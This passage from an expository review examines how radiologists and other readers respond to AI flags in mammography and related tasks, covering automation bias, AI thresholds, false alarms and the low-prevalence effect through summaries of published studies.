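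The effects may differ in size in clinical practice. In the experiments on warnings and timing, the false boxes were placed at random in the breast. A real program's false flags tend to fall on tissue that looks like cancer, and the cancers it misses may also be hard for people to see. Radiologists would probably find random boxes easier to dismiss than real false flags. Kim and colleagues found that false flags swayed inexperienced readers of brain scans but not highly experienced ones, so volunteers may be more easily misled than radiologists.

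The volunteers also worked quickly, averaging less than two seconds per mammogram in the warning experiment at 50% prevalence. They saw one image at a time, with no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the cancers were copies of the same four tumours. A prompt could easily influence such a brief look more than it would a radiologist's full examination.

The disclosure results are the least safe to transfer from volunteers to radiologists, because they depend on how people understand a percentage. Radiologists encounter terms such as sensitivity and PPV at work and know that screening finds few cancers. They might draw the right conclusion from a figure that confused volunteers, or ignore it because they had already formed an opinion of the AI. The volunteer experiments are good evidence that stating the accuracy can backfire, but not that it would do so in a reading room.

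### Clinicians using better and worse AI

Jong Hyuk Lee, Chang Min Park and colleagues at Seoul National University gave clinicians AI systems of different accuracy. RSNA described their paper, *Effect of Human-AI Interaction on Detection of Malignant Lung Nodules on Chest Radiographs*, in a press release. Twenty chest radiologists and ten trainees read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with AI. Half of the readers used a high-accuracy program and half used a low-accuracy one. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), the readers didn't know there were two programs, and the high-accuracy one improved their detection more.

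The investigators also measured "susceptibility", which AuntMinnie defines as changing the original reading to follow the AI's suggestion. Readers were more susceptible to the high-accuracy program, and Park told Healthcare in Europe that this reflected human trust in AI.

But readers could produce this result without forming any opinion of the program, as long as they can often tell good suggestions from bad ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions and then saw a language model's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they switched 64% of the time. When their first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they switched 35% of the time. A radiologist who switched at these same two rates would do so in about 59% of her disagreements with an AI that was right in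 80% of them, and in about 47% if it was right in 40%.

Lee's experiment shows that clinicians benefit more from a better AI and follow it more often. To show that clinicians also adjusted their trust, the investigators would need to compare how often they accepted equally convincing wrong suggestions from each program.

### Telling clinicians how reliable the AI is

There is less evidence on the effect of telling clinicians how accurate the AI is. A review for sonographers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when they knew the system was unreliable, and reports that experts did so too. This account is secondhand, and knowing the system was unreliable may still have affected how often clinicians followed it. Bernstein and colleagues told all their radiologists that each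 program was fairly accurate, so they had no uninformed group for comparison.

People can also make too little use of an AI whose accuracy they know. In the non-medical task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw its answers. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they could have scored about 76% by copying it. Explanations of its answers raised their confidence but not their accuracy. All participants knew the 76% figure, so we can't tell from this experiment whether knowing it helped.

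A score for each case can separate strong flags from weak ones, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do. The radiologist Thomas Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output to counter automation bias, according to RSNA. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence scores with 28 healthcare professionals who made decisions about breast cancer. High scores increased trust but led participants to rely on the AI too much, which reduced their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them agree with the AI less and take longer.

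It makes sense for clinicians to follow confident outputs more readily if those outputs are right more often. A confidence score can therefore help only if it matches the program's record in that setting, so that about 80% of the cases scored 80% have the disease. Even a good score doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. When Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's estimated probabilities, the radiologists still gave them too little weight.

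A designer could instead hide the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, which is called *selective prediction*. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians treating acute respiratory failure, using cases that the AI got wrong. When the clinicians saw the wrong predictions, 50% of their treatment decisions were correct, which was significantly worse than without AI. When the system withheld those predictions, 55% were correct.

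Clinicians new to AI were also more likely to leave patients untreated when the system withheld a prediction, but those with AI experience were not. The newcomers may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, as readers may do when a case isn't flagged, although it only meant that the prediction was uncertain. A system that shows no result both when it finds nothing and when its prediction is uncertain should make clear which reason applies.

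The most useful figure for someone looking at a flag is the false discovery rate (1 − PPV), and for a non-flag it is the false omission rate (1 − NPV). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which two groups of more than 650 mock jurors considered a radiologist sued over a missed brain bleed or cancer. Some read the AI's false discovery rate (half of its positive findings were false), and others its false omission rate (1% of its negative findings were false). The experiment tested how people judge a radiologist afterwards, so it can't show whether these rates would help her read the image. None of the clinician studies above compared radiologists who knew a program's PPV with radiologists who did not.

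### Learning the accuracy from experience

Radiologists who work with a program for months might learn its accuracy without being told, but early experience can mislead them. As Sánchez notes, the radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw ten correct suggestions, but only 70% of the next 40 were correct. A program with 70% accuracy would get its first ten suggestions right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to overestimate its accuracy. A hospital could create the same false impression by demonstrating a new program on a few well-chosen cases.

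The volunteer experiments offer little evidence about learning. Participants in the studies of warnings, wording and timing got no feedback during the main task, so they could judge the prompts only by what they saw in the images. A direct test would show participants the correct answer after each case and change the AI's accuracy partway through. Neither Lee's experiment nor Dratsch's did this. In the American embolism study, radiologists rejected far fewer flags by the second year. This may reflect learning, but the records could not rule out less careful checking.

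It is hard for radiologists to learn a program's accuracy from screening. At 0.7% prevalence, a radiologist who reads 1,000 examinations with the example AI will see about 45 flags, of which about five are right. By chance, the number of correct flags could easily be one or nine, so from her own experience she could estimate a PPV anywhere from 2% to 20%.

She also gets feedback on only some of the flags. If she recalls a flagged woman, further tests will usually show whether the AI was right. If she dismisses the flag and nobody else recalls the woman, she may never find out. A radiologist who starts out sceptical and dismisses most flags will therefore see few results that could change her mind.

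It is even harder for the radiologist to learn whether the AI's non-flags were right. Among the same 1,000 women, the AI would leave about two cancers unflagged. If she also misses them, they may be found only as interval cancers or at the next screening round, long after she has forgotten the images. A screening centre could give her better information by pooling all its readers' results and reporting how many flags and non-flags were wrong.

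## What happens when the AI is set to flag more or fewer cases?

Researchers can run the AI on old mammograms to estimate how many extra false alarms a lower threshold would cause. It is much harder to predict how radiologists would respond to the extra flags.

### The trade-off in screening data

Larsen, Aglen and colleagues ran Transpara, the program used in MASAI, on 122,969 Norwegian examinations that two radiologists had already read without AI (*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, 2022). In two of their scenarios, the AI replaces the second radiologist. The examinations it scores highest go to the consensus discussion, along with any that the first radiologist marked.

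| | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found at screening | Later interval cancers sent to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 10,790 (8.8%) | 3,896 (3.2%) | 752 | – |
| One radiologist, AI flags top 5.8% | 12,724 (10.4%) | 3,357 (2.7%) | 721 | 77 |
| One radiologist, AI flags top 10.1% | 17,394 (14.2%) | 3,412 (2.8%) | 729 | 100 |

Raising the AI's flagging rate from 5.8% to 10.1% adds 4,670 examinations to the consensus discussions, an increase of more than a third. The programme finds eight more cancers as a result. Another 23 of the extra examinations came from women who later had an interval cancer, which the discussion might have caught. Even if it had caught all 23, only 31 of the 4,670 extra examinations (0.7%) would have led to a cancer diagnosis, slightly below the 0.8% of all examinations in the sample that came from women with cancer. The yield is low partly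 because the first radiologist had already cleared all the extra examinations.

The recall rate hardly changes between the two scenarios because Larsen and colleagues counted only women whom the radiologists had recalled, so a new AI flag could not produce a new recall. If the radiologists at the consensus discussion had recalled one in ten of the extra cases, the recall rate would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points.

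In other scenarios, the threshold determines which examinations radiologists read at all. If the AI clears examinations scored 1 to 5 and two radiologists read the rest, the reading volume halves and the programme still finds 735 of the 752 cancers. Clearing scores up to 7 saves another 20% of the readings but misses 16 more cancers. Clearing scores up to 9 saves a further 20% but misses another 66.

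AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports a 2025 American study in which the choice of threshold made an even larger difference. Iris Chen and her colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran Transpara on 26,693 digital mammography examinations that radiologists had read without AI. The program rated each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. They then calculated what would have happened if the hospital had recalled every woman the AI flagged, first counting only elevated scores as flags and then adding intermediate scores. The likelihood ratios in the last row are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

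| | Radiologists | AI, elevated scores only | AI, intermediate and elevated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 13 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The AI's d' works out at about 1.8 for both thresholds, compared with 2.7 for the radiologists. Counting intermediate scores therefore moved the AI's criterion but did not make it better at separating women with cancer from healthy women. The comparison is biased towards the radiologists because doctors investigated the women they recalled, whereas a cancer that the AI alone flagged counted only if it was diagnosed within a year.

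About 20% of the women with cancer had an intermediate score, compared with 28% of the healthy women, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7. A woman with an intermediate score was therefore slightly less likely to have cancer than the average woman screened. The same was true in a smaller group who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image.

At the other extreme, a very high threshold produces few flags, and a relatively high share of them are right. According to AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*, a team led by Diana Miglioretti of the University of California, Davis, tested two commercial programs on 3,468 tomosynthesis examinations. For both programs, the top 2% of scores, about 69 examinations, contained half of the 20 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so about one flag in seven was right.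 Because the sample had only 20 cancers, the true share of cancers that score in the top 2% could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Miglioretti's team would use these flags to choose which women's examinations to read immediately, so that any further imaging could happen the same day. A threshold that leaves half the cancers unflagged is acceptable for this purpose because a radiologist still reads the unflagged examinations later. It would be far too high for a program that cleared unflagged women without a human reading.

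### The cry-wolf effect

In safety-critical industries, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses few dangerous events. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that most of the resulting alarms are false, and that operators may come to respond to them more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

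Some of this decline is good judgement. In the example of 10,000 screened women, if the threshold is lowered so that the AI flags 10% of healthy women instead of 4%, the PPV of a flag halves. The ideal radiologist described earlier would recall about 52% of flagged women at the original threshold but 36% at the lower one. At the lower threshold, she would also clear unflagged women more readily.

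If she kept demanding the same evidence as before, the lower threshold would lead her to find five more cancers but recall about 260 more healthy women. Her weighted error total would rise from about 1,010 to 1,025. With the right adjustment, it would instead fall to 960. A drop in compliance is therefore a mistake only if it is larger than the drop in PPV justifies.

### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

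Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance on silence in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). If the two are fully independent, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance on silence.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. This failure occurred in half of the 80 main trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth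 group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen showed whether they had answered correctly.

| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Alarm with 32 false alarms | Alarm with 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' on the gauge task | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
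| Agreement with a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with a missed failure | – | – | – | 5% |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

The results for misses matched the theory's prediction. Students whose alarm often missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught nearly all the failures it missed, but when the alarm sounded, they responded as fast as students with a perfect alarm. Students with frequent false alarms took four times as long to respond, presumably because they checked the gauge first.

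False alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the aid when it was silent. The false-alarm-prone aid caught every failure, so students should have been free to concentrate on the joystick until it sounded. Yet their average tracking error before any alarm was 243 with this aid, compared with no more than 131 with the perfect aid or without one. With the miss-prone aid it was 182, which was not significantly different from 243. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses because they reduce reliance on both the aid's alarms and its silence.

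The evidence for this second effect comes almost entirely from the joystick task. Students with frequent false alarms agreed with a correctly silent alarm almost as often as students with the perfect alarm did (92% and 93%). They may have watched the gauge early because they expected an alarm in nine trials out of ten and wanted to be ready to judge it. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because watching early should have made responses faster, and these students were slow. If the same thing happened in mammography, radiologists with an over-sensitive AI might clear as many unflagged cases as before but spend more time on each.

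Dixon and colleagues also suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and that false alarms then make them distrust the whole system. The difference in how easily people notice the two errors is probably larger in screening, where a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear, than in the experiment, where students learned of every mistake within 30 seconds.

The results are also hard to apply to screening because the experiment had a different pattern of false alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 80% of safe trials, whereas the AI in the screening example flags only 4% of healthy women. But 56% of the aid's alarms were true, compared with 11% of the AI's flags. The problem would therefore be smaller in screening than in the experiment if people react to how often false alarms interrupt them, but larger if they react to the share of alarms that are false.

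### Raising the false-alarm rate with and without a warning

The aids in Dixon's experiment differed in accuracy as well as in the kind of error they made. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, came closer to changing only the threshold. They asked 70 people, mostly students, to look for mines in sonar images of the seafloor, half of which contained one. An automatic system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Every participant used the system at two settings. At both, its sensitivity (d') was 2 and it classified 83% of images correctly.

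| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Images without a mine that the system flagged | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Mines that it missed | 11 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| PPV of a flag | 87% | 79% |
| NPV of a non-flag | 80% | 88% |

Half the participants learned before each block whether the false-alarm rate was high or low. The others, who weren't told, reported mines more readily when the system raised more flags, and their average criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's criterion hardly changed (1.12 and 1.09). Knocton and colleagues consider the steadier criterion better because mines were equally common in both blocks.

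The uninformed participants' shift toward reporting more mines doesn't mean they trusted individual flags more. The system flagged 57 images at the higher setting and 45 at the lower one, so anyone who followed flags and non-flags as often as before would have reported more mines. The informed participants didn't report more, so they must have rejected a larger share of the flags or become more willing to clear unflagged images. Both are sensible responses to a lower threshold. Knocton and colleagues didn't separate decisions on flagged and unflagged images, so we can't tell which occurred.

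The wording of the instructions may have contributed. Participants read that the system would raise a false alarm in 24% or 12% of trials, but those percentages applied only to images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. The informed group may have discounted flags because they expected twice as many false alarms as they got.

On a questionnaire, informed participants reported more trust in the system than uninformed ones, but the false-alarm rate did not significantly affect trust in either group. The paper nevertheless concludes that false alarms reduced trust among uninformed participants. The system also did not help much at either setting. Participants were right on 81% of images at the lower false-alarm rate and 82% at the higher one, compared with 84% when they worked alone after some practice.

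The sonar study is a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because even at the looser setting about four flags in five were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 0.7%, about 4% of flags would be right at the stricter setting and 3% at the looser one.

### When compliance doesn't fall

More false alarms don't always make people less compliant. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reviews driving-simulator studies in which drivers followed collision warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In other studies, drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even when more than a fifth of the warnings were false.

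Song and Wolfe's own results suggest the opposite. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips that all contained a hazard and pressed a key to show which side it was on. A beep accompanied 80% of the hazards and never gave a false alarm. The drivers responded faster when it sounded, even if it came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared.

In the second experiment, another 48 drivers watched clips, only half of which contained a hazard, and some of the beeps were false. Of every 100 beeps, 80 were right for one group and 50 for the other. Neither group found hazards faster or more often with the beeps than without them. The drivers must have heard the beeps, because on clips without a hazard they answered sooner when one had sounded.

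Ignoring the beeps made sense in the second group. Half of all clips contained a hazard, so a beep that was right half the time carried no information. In the first group, a beep raised the chance of a hazard from 50% to 80%, so ignoring it looks like under-reliance. But these drivers located about 93% of the hazards anyway, which left little room for the beeps to help. The groups also differed in how many hazards the system missed, so the experiment varied the system's accuracy, not just its threshold.

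Song and Wolfe point to the number of false alarms to explain why their drivers ignored the warnings when others had not. The simulator studies in which drivers kept responding to warnings had no more than eight false alarms per session, while theirs had at least 20. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms and then stop responding, whatever the rate. If the limit were 20, a radiologist using the AI in the screening example would reach it after about 500 examinations at the original threshold and about 200 at the lower one. This idea is still a guess, because neither of their experiments varied the number of false alarms while keeping the PPV the same.

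People may also be more forgiving of a mistaken alarm if they can see what caused it. Song and Wolfe cite driving studies that distinguish false alarms from "unnecessary" ones, which are set off by a real event that turns out to be harmless, such as a car that brakes in time. Unnecessary alarms reduced compliance less than false alarms did. In mammography, clinicians might see a flag on a cyst as unnecessary but a flag on ordinary tissue as false. The effect of a lower threshold could therefore depend on which kind of mistaken flag it adds.

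### Experiments that varied the prompts on mammograms

Radiologists complained about false alarms long before today's AI. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious spots on mammograms with prompts. In 2012, AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* quoted Rianne Hupse and her colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands, who wrote that many radiologists thought CAD raised too many false alarms to help them find masses. One proposed remedy was to use CAD "on demand", showing the computer's opinion only when the radiologist asked for it.

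A group that included Bin Zheng and David Gur had already studied how the rate of prompts affects readers. Zheng and colleagues (2001) assessed radiologists under different prompt settings in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004) studied the same question for masses alone in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*.

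*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), a related paper by the group, describes the settings. The study used 120 mammograms with 57 masses and 38 clusters of tiny calcium deposits. In one session the images had no prompts. In the other four, the prompts marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. One reader ignored every marked area and searched only the rest of the image, to test whether the marks disturbed that search.

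Of these settings, only 50% with 0.5 false marks and 90% with 2 resemble the same program at two thresholds. The other two represent a better program (90% with 0.5) and a worse one (50% with 2), so averaging over all four would mix the effect of the threshold with that of accuracy.

The numbers also come from an older technology. A screening examination usually has four images, so two false marks per image would mean about eight per woman. Radiologists would have had to dismiss almost all of them routinely. A modern program that flags 4% of healthy women raises false alarms much less often, and radiologists may respond to its flags quite differently.

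The nearest modern equivalents are experiments on volunteers by Kunar's group. Their experiment on AI accuracy varied the boxes' sensitivity but did not include the false alarms that a lower threshold would have added. Kunar's earlier experiments on when to show the boxes also compared healthy mammograms with and without a box. Volunteers raised more false alarms on those with a box, however the boxes were presented. More false boxes would therefore probably lead people to raise more false alarms, unless the extra boxes also made them sceptical enough to cancel the effect.

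No experiment seems to have measured how often practising clinicians follow the flags and non-flags of the same modern AI at two different thresholds. In Lee's chest X-ray study, radiologists used two programs, but these differed in accuracy. The two Stockholm studies used Lunit's software at different thresholds, but one was done in ordinary screening and the other was an enriched reader study, so any difference in how their radiologists responded to the AI could have come from the setting.

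A hospital that wants to lower its threshold can therefore estimate the extra flags from its own archive, as Larsen and colleagues did, but it has to guess how its radiologists will respond to them. It could reduce the guesswork by lowering the threshold for a random half of examinations, provided the radiologists could see which threshold applied to each flag.

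## How does disease prevalence change what readers do?

Clinicians read differently depending on how common the disease is among their cases, whether or not they use AI. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a yield of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, whereas laboratory search experiments usually put a target in half the images. Many experiments on AI errors used a prevalence closer to the laboratory rate than to the screening rate. AI triage can create similarly high-prevalence lists in ordinary practice when it groups suspicious cases together.

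### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated it with an artificial baggage check in which volunteers searched jumbled pictures of semi-transparent objects for a tool. According to Kunar, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did.

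Detection may fall further when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff points out that a particular sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than the cancer.

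Kunar describes two changes that could explain the effect. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, which raises their criterion, and they stop searching sooner. A higher criterion doesn't change d', but stopping early can lower it, because readers can't recognise a tumour they never looked at. Eye tracking supports the second explanation, because people moved their eyes less when targets were rare and more often failed to look at the target.

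A third possible explanation is that people press the "absent" key out of habit. This seems to account for only some of the misses, because low prevalence still led to more misses after investigators removed such slips. High prevalence can instead increase false alarms. In a study quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people searching simulated baggage raised more false alarms when 98% of the images contained targets. Haste was not the reason, because they didn't answer "present" any faster.

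Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (their criterion was higher by a standardised difference of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') did not reliably change. The criterion shifted about as much for radiologists and airport officers as for novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

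The shift was also larger in experiments that gave people the correct answer after every image. Most of those answers are "no target", so people learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, people sometimes shift the other way and start counting borderline cases as targets when clear ones become scarce. Screening radiologists rarely learn the answer straight away, so Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate how large the effect is in practice.

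### Test cases hidden in ordinary screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nobody reported noticing a case that seemed out of place. Each mammogram went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

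| | Hidden in clinical work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d' | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The values of d' and c are calculated from the published error rates. The increase in misses in the clinic was statistically significant, but the decrease in false alarms was not. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d' could easily be due to chance. In the test session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

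The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated with real patients than in a test, so low motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic. But a false alarm in a test harms no patient, which alone could make radiologists more willing to report cancer there.

A higher miss rate at low prevalence does not prove that readers are making a mistake. Under the formula for the best criterion, a radiologist with a d' of 1.6 should raise c by almost 3 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, if she weighs misses against false alarms the same way at both prevalences. The Boston radiologists raised theirs by 0.44, which was in the right direction but much less than the ideal reader would.

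### Weaker and contrary results in radiology

Other radiology studies have found smaller effects of prevalence. David Gur and colleagues had 14 readers look for several abnormalities on chest images at five levels of prevalence, and found no significant change in AUC. Evans and colleagues point out that AUC doesn't depend on how readily readers call an image abnormal, so it can stay the same while they miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms.

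Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the same data in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* and found, unexpectedly, that readers gave higher confidence ratings when lung nodules were rarer. As prevalence fell from 21% to 2%, the average rating rose from 52.6 to 57.6 for images with a nodule and from 15.4 to 20.1 for those without. A reader who recalled everyone above a fixed rating would therefore have recalled more people when nodules were rare. But the ratings may not reflect recall decisions, because readers could have been using the scale differently when they had fewer clear nodules to compare with.

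Investigators can also change what radiologists expect without changing the images. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, twice. Before most readings, the investigators told them that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal. The stated number had no significant effect on accuracy, again using a measure that does not depend on the criterion, but it did affect how long they looked. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analysed this study together with a similar one and found that radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image at the lowest stated prevalence and 17 to 18 seconds at the highest. This fits the idea that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find little.

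Readers' expectations can also affect their verdicts. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) used patients' clinical histories to change what 33 radiologists expected on 47 chest X-rays, and found that they overcalled when they expected disease to be more common. But Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists looked for three kinds of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%, and missed more of the most common kind. Novices missed all three about equally often.

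Tests also differ from clinical work in ways unrelated to prevalence. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur's group asked nine experienced radiologists to rate screening mammograms, including some they had read in the clinic. Compared with the original recall decisions, the radiologists performed significantly worse in the laboratory and differed more from one another. A change between clinic and test may therefore reflect both prevalence and a general loss of accuracy.

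### The Swedish study with half the women having cancer

The reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues combined high prevalence with an AI system set for ordinary screening. Its 758 mammograms came from screening at Karolinska University Hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women had a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists repeated the double reading and consensus discussion, first without AI and then with it after a six-week break. The investigators did not tell them how many women had cancer.

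In the table below, an examination counts as "flagged" if at least one of the two readers or the AI marked it. Sensitivity and specificity are the results after the consensus discussion, while d' and c come from the flags.

| | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 258 of 758 | 61% | 98% | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| Enriched reading without AI | 444 of 758 | 81% | 67% | 1.42 | −0.28 |
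| Enriched reading with AI | 352 of 758 | 75% | 86% | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| AI alone | 276 of 758 | – | – | 2.25 | 0.63 |

Without AI, the study radiologists recalled 75 more of the women with cancer than the original radiologists had, but also 118 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to call examinations suspicious. The large drop in c fits this explanation.

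But d' also fell, which prevalence alone doesn't usually cause. The study radiologists were different people from the original radiologists, they lacked the biopsy history and symptom reports the original radiologists had, and no patient depended on their decisions. The study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of prevalence.

The consensus discussion also removed a smaller share of false alarms in the enriched reading. In the original screening, it dismissed 11 of the 17 healthy women whom a reader had flagged. In the enriched reading without AI, it dismissed only two of 126 such women, along with 11 women who had cancer. Biopsy history probably helped the original radiologists recognise harmless findings. Even so, a programme can't assume that a consensus discussion will remove false alarms from a high-risk list as well as it does in ordinary screening.

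### How far the AI moved the readers

With the AI, the readers' criterion rose from −0.28 to 0.13, 45% of the way to the AI's own criterion of 0.63. They could have made this shift without knowing the AI's threshold. Without the AI, they had flagged far more examinations than it did, so most of their disagreements were over examinations that the AI left unflagged. Following the AI on some of these was enough to bring their criterion closer to its own.

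Nearly all the changes were dropped flags. Reader one, a role that two radiologists shared, dropped 66 of 321 flags (21%) and added two. Reader two dropped 102 of 251 (41%) and added four. Almost all the dropped flags were on examinations the reader had rated category 3, the least suspicious of the study's three flagged categories. It is unclear whether experience explains the difference between readers, because the paper describes reader two as less experienced in one place and more experienced in another.

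Of the 168 dropped flags, 57 (34%) were on women with cancer. That is far above the 2% break-even point in the earlier example, so as a group these flags were worth keeping. Suppose readers in ordinary screening, where prevalence is 0.7%, dropped flags on the same proportions of women with and without cancer as these readers did. Only about one dropped flag in 280 would then be on a woman with cancer, and dropping them would be right. The readers were following an AI whose threshold suited ordinary screening but not the list they were reading.

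After consensus, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women with the AI than without it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. Fifteen of the 23 were invasive tumours no larger than 15 mm. The readers had added flags to no more than five cancers, so for most of the 16 gains, the radiologists must have dismissed the woman at consensus without the AI and recalled her with it.

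The AI made the readers stricter and also better at telling the two groups of women apart, raising their d' from 1.42 to 1.80. The AI alone had a d' of 2.25, higher than that of the readers who used it.

The readers' willingness to drop a flag depended on what they had seen in the image. The next table combines both readers' counts for four signs of cancer, and one mammogram can show several of them. Calcifications are small specks of calcium, an asymmetry is an area that looks denser in one breast, and architectural distortion is tissue pulled out of its normal pattern.

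| Sign | Flags dropped, out of readings with this sign | Dropped flags on women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 17 of 215 (8%) | 12 of 17 |
| Mass | 73 of 518 (14%) | 29 of 73 |
| Asymmetry | 34 of 166 (20%) | 4 of 34 |
| Architectural distortion | 46 of 202 (23%) | 10 of 46 |

Readers seldom changed their minds about calcifications, but when they did they were usually wrong. They dropped flags on asymmetries and distortions more often, and were usually right to do so. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that erroneous changes were more common with the subtler signs, but their counts support this only for changes overall. Wrongly dropped flags made up 5% to 6% of readings with calcifications, masses or distortions and 2% of those with asymmetries. Readers also dropped fewer flags when the mammogram showed more signs. Reader one dropped 25% of flags when there was one sign and about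 7% when there were three or more.

These results come from three radiologists, who always read without the AI first and with it second. They did no second reading without AI, so practice or a change of approach between sessions could explain some of the changes. The average time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds, which could reflect practice, reliance on the AI or both. However, the main result, that the radiologists became stricter, is the opposite of one likely effect of this order. By the second session they had good reason to expect many cancers, which should have made them readier to flag.

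### Reading lists sorted by risk

A triage program that sorts cases by risk changes the prevalence in each reading list. The example AI described earlier would produce a flagged list in which 11% of the women have cancer and an unflagged list in which 0.2% do. A radiologist who read 100 mammograms a day from the unflagged list would see a cancer about once every four days.

The prevalence of cancer in the flagged list is the PPV of a flag. A radiologist who is already more willing to recall women because cancer is common in this list should not become even more willing because the AI flagged a particular woman. The AI flagged everyone on the list, so that would count the same evidence twice. A score that distinguishes more suspicious cases from less suspicious ones within the list would still add information.

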